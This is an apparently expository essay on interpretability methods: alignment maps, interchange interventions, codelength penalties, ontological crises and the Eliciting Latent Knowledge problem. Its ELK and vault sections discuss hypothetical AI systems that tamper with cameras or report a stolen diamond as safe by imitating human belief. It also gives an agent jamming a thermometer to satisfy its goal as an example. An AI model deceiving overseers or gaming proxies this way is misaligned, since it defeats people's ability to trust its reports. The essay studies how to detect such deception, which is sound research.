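An alignment map expresses an algorithm's variables in terms of a network's activations. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the algorithm and the network give the same output. In earlier experiments on this task, a rotation was enough to find the algorithm in a trained network.

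### The theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test excludes almost nothing if $\phi$ can be any invertible function. Under five assumptions, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of all finite texts.
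- Different inputs produce different activation vectors at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the correct output for every input.

The proof constructs $\phi$ one layer at a time. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the algorithm needs one coordinate for $B_1$. Let $\phi$ map the activation vector for input 3 to $(3, 3)$ and the vector for input 7 to $(7, 7)$. Each coordinate then identifies the input, so it determines $B_1$ and everything else the algorithm computes.

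Copying the first coordinate from input 7 into the run on input 3 gives $(7, 3)$. No input produces this pair by itself, so the proof can define where $\phi^{-1}$ sends it. The pair identifies which swap took place, and this determines the algorithm's answer. The proof then maps the pair to an unused activation vector from which the later layers produce that answer, so $\phi^{-1}$ is in effect a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. There are only countably many such pairs but uncountably many suitable vectors, so each pair can have its own vector.

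The theorem applies only when the algorithm and the network produce the same output for every ordinary input, so only the intermediate steps are arbitrary. The interventions can only use values that actual inputs produce. The proof also relies on real numbers with unlimited precision. A 16-bit coordinate has at most 65,536 values, so it couldn't give every input in a larger set its own value.

The theorem shows that a suitable $\phi$ exists, but not that training would find one from limited data or that the result would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues call the construction a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem also doesn't apply when $\phi$ must be linear.

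### Random networks that pass the test

Experiments are needed to show whether training can find such maps. Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of alignment map. For the simplest, they left the neurons as they were and searched for the best ones to swap. The linear maps were rotations or reflections. The non-linear maps were invertible neural networks, which could be made more powerful by adding layers or making them wider.

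The first task, hierarchical equality, was a numerical version of the shape task. The network had three layers of 16 neurons and was more than 99% accurate. With linear maps, interchange-intervention accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which suggested that the network stored $B_1$ and $B_2$ mainly in its earlier layers. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the choice of map.

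The most powerful maps also reached over 80% accuracy (guessing would get about 50%) on randomly initialised networks, which had learned nothing about the task. As training went on, simpler maps reached higher accuracy.

The second task used language models from the Pythia family. A typical prompt introduced Juana and Kristi, then described Kristi giving something to someone, and the correct completion was "Juana". The algorithm stored the order of the names in its one internal variable and used it to choose between them. The researchers tested models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and intervened on the middle layer.

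Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet with non-linear maps, randomly initialised models of every size reached 100%. These models can't solve the task, so they don't satisfy the theorem's last assumption, and the result goes beyond what was proved. The two smallest models scored lower after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that training made the information in these models' activations harder for the map to extract.

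The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. How early the test succeeded depended on the map:

| Alignment map | Result for the 410-million-parameter model |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, 8 layers | Near-perfect at every stage, including before training |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | Similar, but with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
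| Linear | Close to perfect only at the end of training, roughly following the model's own accuracy |

Two results show that practical maps still have limits. When the test prompts used names that hadn't appeared in the map's training data, accuracy was low, so the maps had probably memorised facts about particular names. On hierarchical equality, no map exceeded about 50% accuracy for an algorithm that copies the first object into a variable. The researchers attribute this to the non-linear map being too small, since the network's activations did seem to identify the object.

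A high score from a powerful map is therefore weak evidence about a network. It is more informative to know how simple the map could be, and for Pythia this changed with training. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to read the linear results as support for linear representations, but say they can't justify this formally. They argue that without a restriction to linear maps, there is no principled way to trade off a map's complexity against its accuracy, a problem they call the non-linear representation dilemma.

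### Rocks and waterfalls

Philosophers met the same problem decades earlier. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton without inputs or outputs. A finite automaton is a simple machine that moves through a fixed set of states. A rock, for example, is in a slightly different physical state at each moment, so one can pair its states, in order, with the states the automaton moves through. John Searle made a similar claim about programs. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) quotes both claims.

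David Chalmers replied in 1996 that an object implements a computation only if it has separate parts that correspond to the parts of the computation and affect one another in the corresponding way, so a list of paired states isn't enough. The rock doesn't meet this requirement because nothing guarantees that it would have gone through the right states if the computation had started differently.

Interchange interventions test for this kind of causal structure, but the theorem shows that passing these tests isn't enough to rule out a contrived mapping. Chalmers's requirement concerns parts of the object, whereas an unrestricted $\phi$ can define new "parts" that mix all the neurons in a layer. Geiger and colleagues therefore define implementation relative to a permitted class of such redescriptions, which leaves open which class to permit.

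In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson replies by asking how much of the computation the mapping does. Suppose someone claims that a waterfall plays chess. To use it, they would need a procedure that turns a chess position into a state of the waterfall and the waterfall's later state into a move. Aaronson thinks it overwhelmingly likely that any such procedure would solve the chess problem without making essential use of the waterfall.

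The map in the theorem's proof fits this description closely, because it computes the algorithm's answer and then finds an activation vector that makes the network output that answer. Something similar probably happened with the untrained Pythia models. They passed information about the names from layer to layer but couldn't do the task, so the trained map must have supplied the missing computation.

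### Charging for the map

A natural response is to charge for the map's description. Suppose Bob has the network, the inputs and a list of $n$ swaps, and Alice wants to send him the algorithm's output $y_i$ after each swap $I_i$ on base input $x_i$. The codelength is

$$L(\phi) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_\phi(y_i \mid x_i, I_i),$$

where $p_\phi$ is the probability that the network gives to the output when $\phi$ carries out the swap. Researchers already minimise the second term when they train an alignment map, because it is the usual cross-entropy loss. They leave out $L(\phi)$. Adding it provides the missing exchange rate: an extra bit in the map is worthwhile if it saves more than one bit on the outputs.

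This would give the lookup table a long description length. With 1,000 inputs there are 999,000 ordered pairs of different inputs, so a table with a yes-or-no answer for each pair takes up to 999,000 bits. Alice would need as many bits to send the answers without a network or a map.

The trade-off between a map's accuracy and its description length depends on the number of swaps, which the researcher chooses. Suppose a linear map is right 95% of the time, while a non-linear map is always right but takes 100,000 more bits to describe. If there are two possible outputs and the linear map's probabilities match its accuracy, encoding each output takes an average of 0.29 bits with the linear map and none with the non-linear one. The non-linear map gives the shorter total codelength after about 350,000 swaps. Since 600 inputs can make 360,000 pairs to swap between, a researcher could reverse the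 result by making more pairs from the same inputs.

In ordinary probing, the supply of labels limits $n$, but here the algorithm can generate labels for as many swaps as someone tries. The trade-off between a map's complexity and its errors depends on $n$ and, as with probes, on the prior over maps. This trade-off is a principled way to find the shortest message for a given set of outputs, but not to decide which algorithm a network implements, since that shouldn't depend on the number of swaps.

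*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) also uses a two-part code, consisting of an explanation of a network and the bits needed to correct its errors, but doesn't add the two terms together. It argues that because the researcher has the network itself, and not noisy observations of it, the researcher can set a maximum error and look for the simplest explanation that stays within it. This removes the direct dependence on $n$, much as a loss threshold does for surplus description length. The researcher still has to choose the maximum error and the prior.

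Gauderis and colleagues' framework includes a penalty for relating a network's components to human concepts, which is close to the length of an alignment map. But they describe this penalty as "less explored" and focus on shortening the network's own description. They don't measure the penalty, and no published study appears to give the length of an alignment map in bits. Sutter and colleagues varied the number and width of the map's layers, which ranks maps within one family by complexity but doesn't give a codelength.

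Measuring a map's description length also wouldn't solve the problem if the description could be any program. The proof's map is huge when written as a table, but a short program could generate it. The program would identify the two inputs by search, run the algorithm and find an unused activation vector that leads to the right answer. This might take only a few lines of code for someone who already has the network and the algorithm.

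By comparison, a rotation of 16 neurons has 120 free parameters, which take about 800 bits at $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits each when $n$ is 10,000. The contrived program might be no longer than the genuine rotation. But the program would run very slowly, so a time limit like the one in the definition of epiplexity could exclude it. A time limit would be less effective for an easy task, because a map that computes the answer itself would also be fast.

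Comparing the network with an untrained copy is a more practical check, as it is for probes. If the network learned the algorithm during training, the untrained copy should need a map with a longer description to reach the same interchange-intervention accuracy. The Pythia results suggest that the difference would be large, because a linear map eventually reached near-perfect accuracy on the trained model, while the untrained model needed a non-linear map.

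### Readable but unused

A short map can still be misleading, because a network may contain information that it never uses. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with an added neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine but has no connections to later layers. A probe could read gender from this neuron with a very short codelength, but the neuron would have no effect on the model's behavior.

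Information can be decodable from a system without the system using it. Geiger and colleagues list three conditions for part of a system to represent a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the property. A codelength is evidence only about the first condition, and testing the second requires an intervention.

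Sutter, Yao and colleagues studied two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B, which was over 99% accurate on the task, and found that the type of intervention matters. One plausible algorithm adds the ones digits, then adds the tens digits along with any carry. The carry is 1 for 27 + 64 and 0 for 18 + 11. If the model works this way, copying the carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

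Earlier work had found that rotations couldn't align the model with this algorithm. Sutter, Yao and colleagues allowed a slightly larger family of maps, each a rotation followed by an invertible linear map on just two of the coordinates. The swaps now had strong effects of the kind the algorithm predicts. By the usual standard, this would count as evidence that they had found the carry variable.

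In the two coordinates at layer 20, where the swaps worked best, one direction separated prompts with a carry from prompts without one, and a perpendicular direction shifted the model's answer by 10. The map had connected these two directions.

A simplified version shows how a linear map can do this. Let $d$ be 1 if there is a carry and 0 if there isn't, and let $s$ be an amount added to the tens digit, which is normally 0. The map uses the new coordinates $u = d$ and $v = d - s$, and the intervention swaps $u$:

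| | $d$ | $s$ | $u$ | $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 27 + 64 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source, 18 + 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base after swapping $u$ | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Keeping $v$ at 1 while $u$ falls to 0 forces $s$ to become −1, so the answer drops from 91 to 81. This can happen even if the model has no connection between $d$ and $s$. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can produce one whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. Restricting alignment maps to linear functions therefore doesn't guarantee a genuine match.

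To test whether the model needed these directions, they removed both from its activations at layer 20. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random directions left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points over ten trials. So the model could add almost as well without these two directions, even though the carry was easy to read and the swaps worked.

The drop of 0.3 points is larger than expected from the random trials, so the directions may play a small part. Because language models can also compensate for missing components, an ablation like this can't prove that a component normally goes unused. The researchers accept this but consider the result strong evidence.

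For comparison, they trained the same kind of map on ordinary subject-verb agreement, which Pythia-1b does perform. In that case, the direction that separated singular from plural subjects could also be the one that changed the verb. A researcher can check whether one direction does both before trusting a successful swap.

Counting the map's description length would hardly have exposed the parasite feature, because the extra linear map acts on two coordinates and so has only four numbers, or about 40 bits at 10 bits each. A codelength can show that a map is too complicated to be informative, but a map this small requires testing whether the network relies on the information the map extracts.

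## Can codelengths price a bridge between world models?

An agent needs a bridge when it replaces its world model but keeps its goals. Suppose a programmer tells a machine to keep a room at 20 degrees, and the machine's world model explains temperature by the movement of atoms. If the machine later adopts a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the goal may refer to something the new model doesn't contain. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, using "ontology" to mean a world model. The agent can't plan towards the goal until it can compute the old variables from the new ones.

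One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal over the agent's sensor readings, which keep their meaning when the world model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because programmers care about the room, and the readings are only a proxy for it.

The difference between the room's temperature and the thermometer's reading also makes it hard to choose a bridge. Suppose the new world model allows for a thermometer that sticks. One bridge translates "temperature" as the average energy of the particles in the room, and another translates it as the thermometer's reading. They agree whenever the thermometer works. Both fit all of the new model's predictions, because a bridge only redescribes states the model has already predicted. Yet with the second bridge, an agent could achieve its goal by jamming the thermometer at 20 degrees.

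A codelength gives one way to choose. Let $z_i$ be the new model's state in case $i$, and let $y_i$ be the label, the value of the old variable. Each candidate bridge $b$ gets the score

$$L(b) + L(\text{data} \mid b) = L(b) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_b(y_i \mid z_i),$$

and the lowest score wins. This is the two-part code for part-of-speech tags, with world-model states in place of ELMo's vectors. The first term is necessary because an unrestricted map can match almost anything, as the theorem on alignment maps showed.

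### Matching two models without labels

De Blanc's own method has no term for the length of the bridge and needs no labels. It compares how the two models work. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. For every action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. A map $\phi$ turns a new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a second map $\psi$ goes the other way. With 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the aim is

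$$\psi T_0^x \phi \approx T_1^x, \qquad \phi T_1^x \psi \approx T_0^x, \qquad A_0 \phi \approx A_1, \qquad A_1 \psi \approx A_0.$$

The first condition means that one can translate a new state into the old model, take the action there, translate the result back and get roughly what the new model predicts. De Blanc adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences for all these approximations and searches for the maps with the smallest total. (The paper's formula for the total multiplies the sensor terms by an extra map. This doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices and is presumably a misprint.)

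He tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five locations. The search found several local optima. The best of ten runs matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, and split the new middle location about equally between the two old inner locations. Under this bridge the agent's goal is still to stand at the right end, as one would hope.

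De Blanc observes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This holds for the old model, where every location returns to itself with a probability of at least 0.85, but in the new model the middle location returns to itself with a probability of only 0.28.

He calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models. The bridge is a table with an entry for each pair of states, so it has 20 entries for the corridor and a trillion for two models with a million states each. Without a term for length, the method would select an arbitrary table over a simple rule whenever the table's divergence was even slightly smaller.

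Another problem is that the sensor terms would favour the thermometer bridge in exactly the states where the choice matters. Suppose the old model assumes that the thermometer always shows the true temperature, and the new model is in a state where the room is at 30 degrees and the thermometer has stuck at 20. If $\phi$ translated this state as "30 degrees", the old model would give the actual reading a probability of zero, and the divergence would be infinite. The map therefore has to give some weight to "20 degrees", and the sensor term shrinks as that weight grows. If the old model instead gave the wrong reading a probability of 1%, the correct translation would add only 6.6 bits, which the other terms might outweigh.

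### Translating a model or imitating a person

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine the same choice for a bridge between an AI system's world model and a human's. They imagine an automated vault that guards a diamond. A predictor takes the start of a camera recording and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts the rest of the recording. The system then searches for plans whose predicted recordings look good to people. Some of these plans might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the recording would look just as good.

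To predict such a recording correctly, the predictor presumably has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state. The researchers want to train a reporter, a model that reads this state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, so a reporter is a bridge between the two.

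In the main test case, the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. Two reporters are possible:

- The direct translator computes the human's variables from the predictor's. For example, the predictor may record what is at every position in space, while the human thinks of the diamond as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The translator goes through the positions, finds the diamond and picks the description that fits.
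- The human simulator uses only the actions and the recording, including the predicted part. It works out what a person who saw them would believe.

The translator and the simulator both answer correctly whenever a person can tell what happened. After an undetectable theft, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, and the simulator reports that it is safe. People can reliably label only the cases they understand, so their labels may never distinguish the two reporters.

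### Which reporter is shorter?

The translator seems shorter at first, because it needs only the functions that define human concepts, while the simulator has to contain the human's whole model and a procedure for reasoning with it. Training a separate reporter for each kind of question could widen the gap. Each translator would then need only a few concepts, but a simulator would still need most of the human model.

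But the simulator's length depends only on the human's model, while the translator's also depends on how far the predictor's variables are from human ones. To use invented numbers, suppose the simulator takes 50,000 bits, and the translator takes 5,000 plus 10,000 for every layer of abstraction between the two models, such as the step from rigid bodies to molecules or from molecules to atoms. The translator is then 5,000 bits shorter than the simulator if there are four layers, but 5,000 bits longer if there are five.

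Christiano and colleagues concede that this can't go on forever in physics, because the physical world has finite complexity. They think other mismatches could be worse, and that existing deep networks are complex enough internally to make a long translation plausible. A comment on *Implications of automated ontology identification* makes the same point, that a strong simplicity requirement on the reporter could rule out the direct translator.

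If the bridge is a program, its length need not grow much with the number of variables in the predictor. The code for a loop that searches every position for the diamond is about as long for a thousand positions as for a trillion. But a probe with a separate weight for each input would need far more bits for the trillion. The choice of probe family could therefore decide which reporter looks shorter.

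The simulator may also take fewer bits than its contents suggest, because Bob already has the predictor and Alice doesn't have to send anything he can find inside it. A predictor trained on human writing may already compute what people would say, so the simulator may need only enough bits to point to that computation. Christiano and colleagues raise a related worry that, as language models become harder to understand, it may be unclear whether their words express what the models have computed or only predict what a person would say.

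### Penalties and counterexamples

The report considers several penalties that might favour the direct translator and looks for a counterexample to each. Each penalty is added to the reporter's loss on the labelled questions. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* later added the last entry in the table.

| What the penalty discourages | Why it might work | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
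| Long descriptions | The simulator contains a model of human reasoning | The translator is longer if the predictor is complex enough |
| Long computations | The simulator has to reason through the human's whole model | That reasoning may be easy in the training cases |
| Using variables that the predictor computes late | The simulator needs the finished recording | What a person will believe may be clear before what is true |
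| Working with many different predictors | The simulator needs only a predicted recording | The simulator can check for one predictor and answer nonsense with all others |
| Inconsistent answers across inputs | The simulator handles each input separately | A reporter can choose answers that look consistent |
| Answers that vary too little | The translator's answers depend on the predictor's hidden state | A simulator can use that state as a random seed to choose among possible worlds |

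In the counterexample about late variables, a skilled robber first makes the camera show a safe diamond forever, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, although the theft is still undecided. A reporter that answers as soon as it can will output that the diamond is safe.

The penalty on long descriptions is essentially $L(b)$, so the counterexample to that penalty also applies to the codelength score. The penalty on computation plays the same role as the time limit in epiplexity. Christiano and colleagues consider the counterexample to this penalty less decisive than the earlier ones. The predictor has already done the reasoning, and the translator can reuse the results. If the training data contained reasoning problems that were hard for the simulator, the translator might still need less computation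 than the simulator as the predictor grew. They leave this as an open direction.

The penalty on reporters that work with many predictors suggests a control for probing. A researcher could scramble the predictor's hidden variables but keep its predicted recording. A reporter that still gives sensible answers doesn't depend on those variables and is probably simulating a person. Training another reporter on the recording alone would show how many bits the hidden variables save.

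### What a codelength adds

The best argument for codelengths is that researchers can measure them. The ideal $L(b)$ would be the length of the shortest program that computes the bridge given the new model, a form of conditional Kolmogorov complexity. As *Unifying Two Types of Scaling Laws* (2025) notes, no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for arbitrary strings. An online code is computable, and its length includes the extra bits needed while the map is being learned. It gives a reproducible ranking if every candidate is tested with the same learner, inputs and loss threshold, and control tasks serve as baselines.

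The codelength, however, is computed from a set of labels, not from a particular bridge. If two bridges give the same answers in every training case, there is only one set of labels to encode. A probe trained on those labels may end up close to either bridge or to neither. An online codelength on human labels therefore can't show whether the translator or the simulator is simpler.

A researcher can compare two known bridges by labeling the same inputs with each, then measuring the surplus description length of both sets of labels at the same threshold. The inputs need to include many cases where the bridges disagree, because a difference confined to rare inputs barely changes either surplus or excess description length.

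### Ten cases in 10,000

A few cases provide little evidence, as an invented example shows. Two bridges give identical probabilities on 9,990 of 10,000 labelled cases. On the other ten, which have yes-or-no labels, the right bridge gives the true answer a probability of 0.99 and the wrong bridge gives it 0.01. Encoding one of these ten labels takes 0.01 bits with the right bridge and 6.64 bits with the wrong one.

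| Labels in the ten cases | Right bridge (bits) | Wrong bridge (bits) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.1 | 66.4 | Right bridge, by 66.3 |
| Five correct, five wrong | 33.3 | 33.3 | None |
| All wrong | 66.4 | 0.1 | Wrong bridge, by 66.3 |
| No labels | 0 | 0 | None |

With correct labels, the data takes about 66 fewer bits to encode with the right bridge than with the wrong one. At $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits per parameter, which is 6.64 bits here, this saving offsets about ten extra parameters. If the right bridge takes 5,000 bits to describe and the wrong one 4,900, the wrong bridge has a total codelength 34 bits shorter, even though it makes ten clear mistakes.

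The difference is also small compared with the error in measuring a map's codelength. Changing the probe's size shifted the online codelength for ELMo's first layer by about 10%, and even a 2% error in a 5,000-bit map would be 100 bits.

More data would help if the labels were correct. At the same rate, about 1,000 of a million cases would separate the bridges, and the right bridge would encode their labels in about 6,600 fewer bits. Encoding each parameter would take 10 bits instead of 6.6. So with enough data, the right bridge would give the shorter total codelength, whatever the fixed difference in length between the bridges.

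Mistakes by the labeller change this conclusion. Random mistakes spread over all the cases do little harm, because most of them fall where the bridges agree and add the same number of bits to both scores. But people are most likely to mislabel deceptive cases, which are the ones that separate a translator from a simulator of human judgment. If the labeller gets most of these wrong, more data increases the simulator's lead. Christiano and colleagues make the same observation about reporters, noting that any human mistake in the labels favours the simulator because it reproduces the mistake.

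If a careful researcher removes every case that people could have misjudged, the data part is equal and the shorter bridge wins, as in the last row of the table. *Eliciting latent knowledge* assumes this situation in its analysis of penalties. The score then favors the correct bridge only if that bridge is the shorter one, and the counterexamples give reasons to doubt that it is.

### Where the labels come from

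An agent that changes its own world model has a further problem with labels, because there may be nobody to ask what the old variables "really" were. It could run its old model on past sensor readings and use the results as labels, but a bridge that reproduces the old model's inferences would then have no errors, even where those inferences were wrong. In the thermometer example, the old model would label a room at 30 degrees with a stuck thermometer as 20 degrees, and the thermometer bridge would score better for matching that label, as it did with the human labeller.

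De Blanc's method doesn't need labels, but it needs full descriptions of both models' states and transitions, which researchers rarely have for a trained network. A programmer could instead label a few cases by hand, using independent instruments to check the temperature. These cases would be more useful than a large number of routine ones if some involve a faulty thermometer.

### Upper bounds and a shifting distribution

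Even with correct labels, the model part of the codelength can put two bridges in the wrong order. A measured codelength is only an upper bound on the shortest description, and training can leave it far above that minimum, as in Shaw and colleagues' parity experiment. Suppose the translator's shortest description takes 3,000 bits and the simulator's takes 5,000. If training finds a 9,000-bit version of the translator and a 6,000-bit version of the simulator, the simulator looks shorter.

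Finding a shorter description of a map lowers the upper bound on its complexity, but no general method can show that no shorter description exists. The ranking is therefore reliable only for the kind of probe that produced it. It may still be useful to someone who plans to train a reporter with the same kind of probe, because which map that probe tends to learn matters more for this purpose than which map has the shortest program.

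The score also applies only to the distribution of cases that produced it. Perhaps ten in 10,000 ordinary plans lead to hidden theft, but the vault's planner doesn't choose plans at random. If it searches 10,000 plans for the one that looks safest, and the wrong bridge rates the ten that lead to hidden theft as perfectly safe, the planner may choose one of those ten. A difference of 66 bits in the training data could then determine almost every outcome that matters.

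De Blanc's objective is less exposed to this problem because it counts each state once, however rarely the state occurs. To get a similar effect with a codelength, one could measure it on inputs that include many separating cases, or report the data part separately for routine and unusual cases. Either would require knowing the unusual cases beforehand.

### When a translation must exist

Another approach is to ask when two world models must have a bridge between them. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that make the same predictions about two observable quantities, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each agent explains them with its own latent variable, which it infers but doesn't observe. Both latents must satisfy mediation, meaning that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once the latent's value is known. A latent is natural if it also satisfies redundancy, meaning that one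 can work out its value from either $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the detailed states of two separated chunks of the gas. Either chunk reveals the temperature, and given the temperature, the state of one chunk provides no further information about the other.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that a natural latent is a function of any other latent that satisfies mediation. Roughly, the other agent's latent must capture everything that $X_1$ and $X_2$ share, because otherwise they would still be related after fixing its value. Each observable reveals the natural latent, so the other agent's latent must capture that too. No weaker condition would guarantee a translation, because the other agent could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as its latent. Both satisfy mediation, so a latent that is always translatable must be a function of each.

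The agents only need to agree about $X_1$ and $X_2$, not about other observations. An improved world model could therefore still qualify, as long as it keeps the old predictions for these two.

When its conditions hold only approximately, the theorem limits the entropy of the natural latent given the other latent, which is the uncertainty that remains after translation. This entropy corresponds to the data part of a bridge, and the theorem doesn't limit the model part. For example, suppose the second agent represents 1,000 possible temperatures by arbitrary code numbers. The code number determines the temperature exactly, so the remaining entropy is zero, but the table that decodes it takes about 8,500 bits.

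An approximate guarantee also offers little protection against errors in rare cases. Suppose the old variable is whether the diamond is in the vault, and the observables are the recordings of two cameras. If a thief fools both cameras in one case out of 1,000, each recording leaves only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the diamond on average. The redundancy condition nearly holds, but an error this small still allows a translation that is wrong about every hidden theft.

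### A short program between two concepts

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* gives a version of the theorem that does concern length. A Solomonoff inductor is an idealised reasoner that favours hypotheses with short programs. In the essay's example, one inductor orders an unfamiliar drink by pointing at a glass, and the bartender, also an inductor, serves the right kind. The essay is about how the two can share a category after only a couple of examples.

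It treats each glass as a string of data. A natural latent is now a string that separates what the glasses have in common from the details of each one. Mediation requires that the shared string plus a separate string of details for every glass be close to the shortest description of all the glasses. Redundancy requires that the shared string plus one glass's details be close to the shortest description of that glass alone. If the customer and the bartender each find a string that meets both conditions, a short program computes either string from the other, so the information distance between the two strings is small.

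This rules out the arbitrary code numbers. A description of the gas that used them would also have to include the decoding table or repeat the temperature elsewhere, so it would no longer be close to the shortest. So under some conditions, a bridge between two concepts must be short.

These conditions are demanding, though. The essay assumes that both inductors use the same computer, share their background knowledge and already divide the scene into the same glasses. It acknowledges that a natural latent may not exist and that nobody can compute these lengths. The programs in its proofs may also be too slow to use. One runs every program of a given length until a particular one halts. A learner with limited time might therefore fail to find a short bridge even where the theorem guarantees that one exists.

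*Natural Abstractions*, a critique of Wentworth's wider research programme written mostly by Erik Jenner, separates the hypothesis that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from the hypothesis that a particular mathematical account of redundant information describes those abstractions. The theorems show what follows if two models contain natural latents, but whether trained networks and people share them is an empirical question. Measured codelengths could provide some of the evidence.

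### A small experiment

A simulated vault would be enough to test whether the score picks the right bridge. The researcher would write two world models. The detailed one contains the positions of the diamond, a thief and a picture that can cover the camera, as well as the resulting camera image. The simple one has a single variable, whether the diamond is in the vault, and infers it from the image.

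The correct bridge looks up the diamond's position. The deceptive bridge applies the simple model's inference to the image. They disagree only when the picture hides an empty pedestal. The experiment then has four steps:

1. Generate 10,000 training cases, with a chosen number $k$ of hidden thefts, and a held-out set in which half the cases are hidden thefts.
2. Use each bridge to label another set of inputs, half of them hidden thefts. Measure the surplus description length of each set of labels at the same loss threshold, as an estimate of $L(b)$.
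3. Compute each bridge's data part on the training labels, and add it to the estimate of $L(b)$.
4. Train new probes on the training labels, and record which bridge they agree with on the held-out thefts.

Suppose the correct bridge gives the right label for each theft a probability of 0.99 and the other bridge gives it 0.01. Each correctly labelled theft then favours the correct bridge by 6.63 bits. If the correct bridge's estimated length is 2,000 bits greater, the score should switch to it at about 302 thefts. The new probes might also switch near that number. If they switch at ten thefts or at 5,000, or learn something that matches neither bridge, the score is a poor guide to what training produces.

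Repeating the experiment with different values of $k$ and rates of labelling error would test the ten-in-10,000 argument directly. To make the correct bridge longer without changing the deceptive one, the researcher could pass the hidden positions through a fixed, invertible scrambling function and leave the image as it is. With enough scrambling, the deceptive bridge should become the shorter one.

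The comparison also needs several kinds of probe and a control task in which each diamond position has a fixed random label. Both bridges are simple programs, so the researcher can write them in the same programming language and compare their compressed lengths with the probes' estimates. If the ranking of the bridges by length changes between kinds of probe, or differs from the ranking of the compressed programs, the researcher can't use the estimates to choose between them.

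A harder version would replace the detailed model with a network trained to predict the camera image. The simulation would still provide the diamond's true position, but nobody could write the correct bridge in advance, so the researcher could test only whether the lowest-scoring bridge reveals the hidden thefts.
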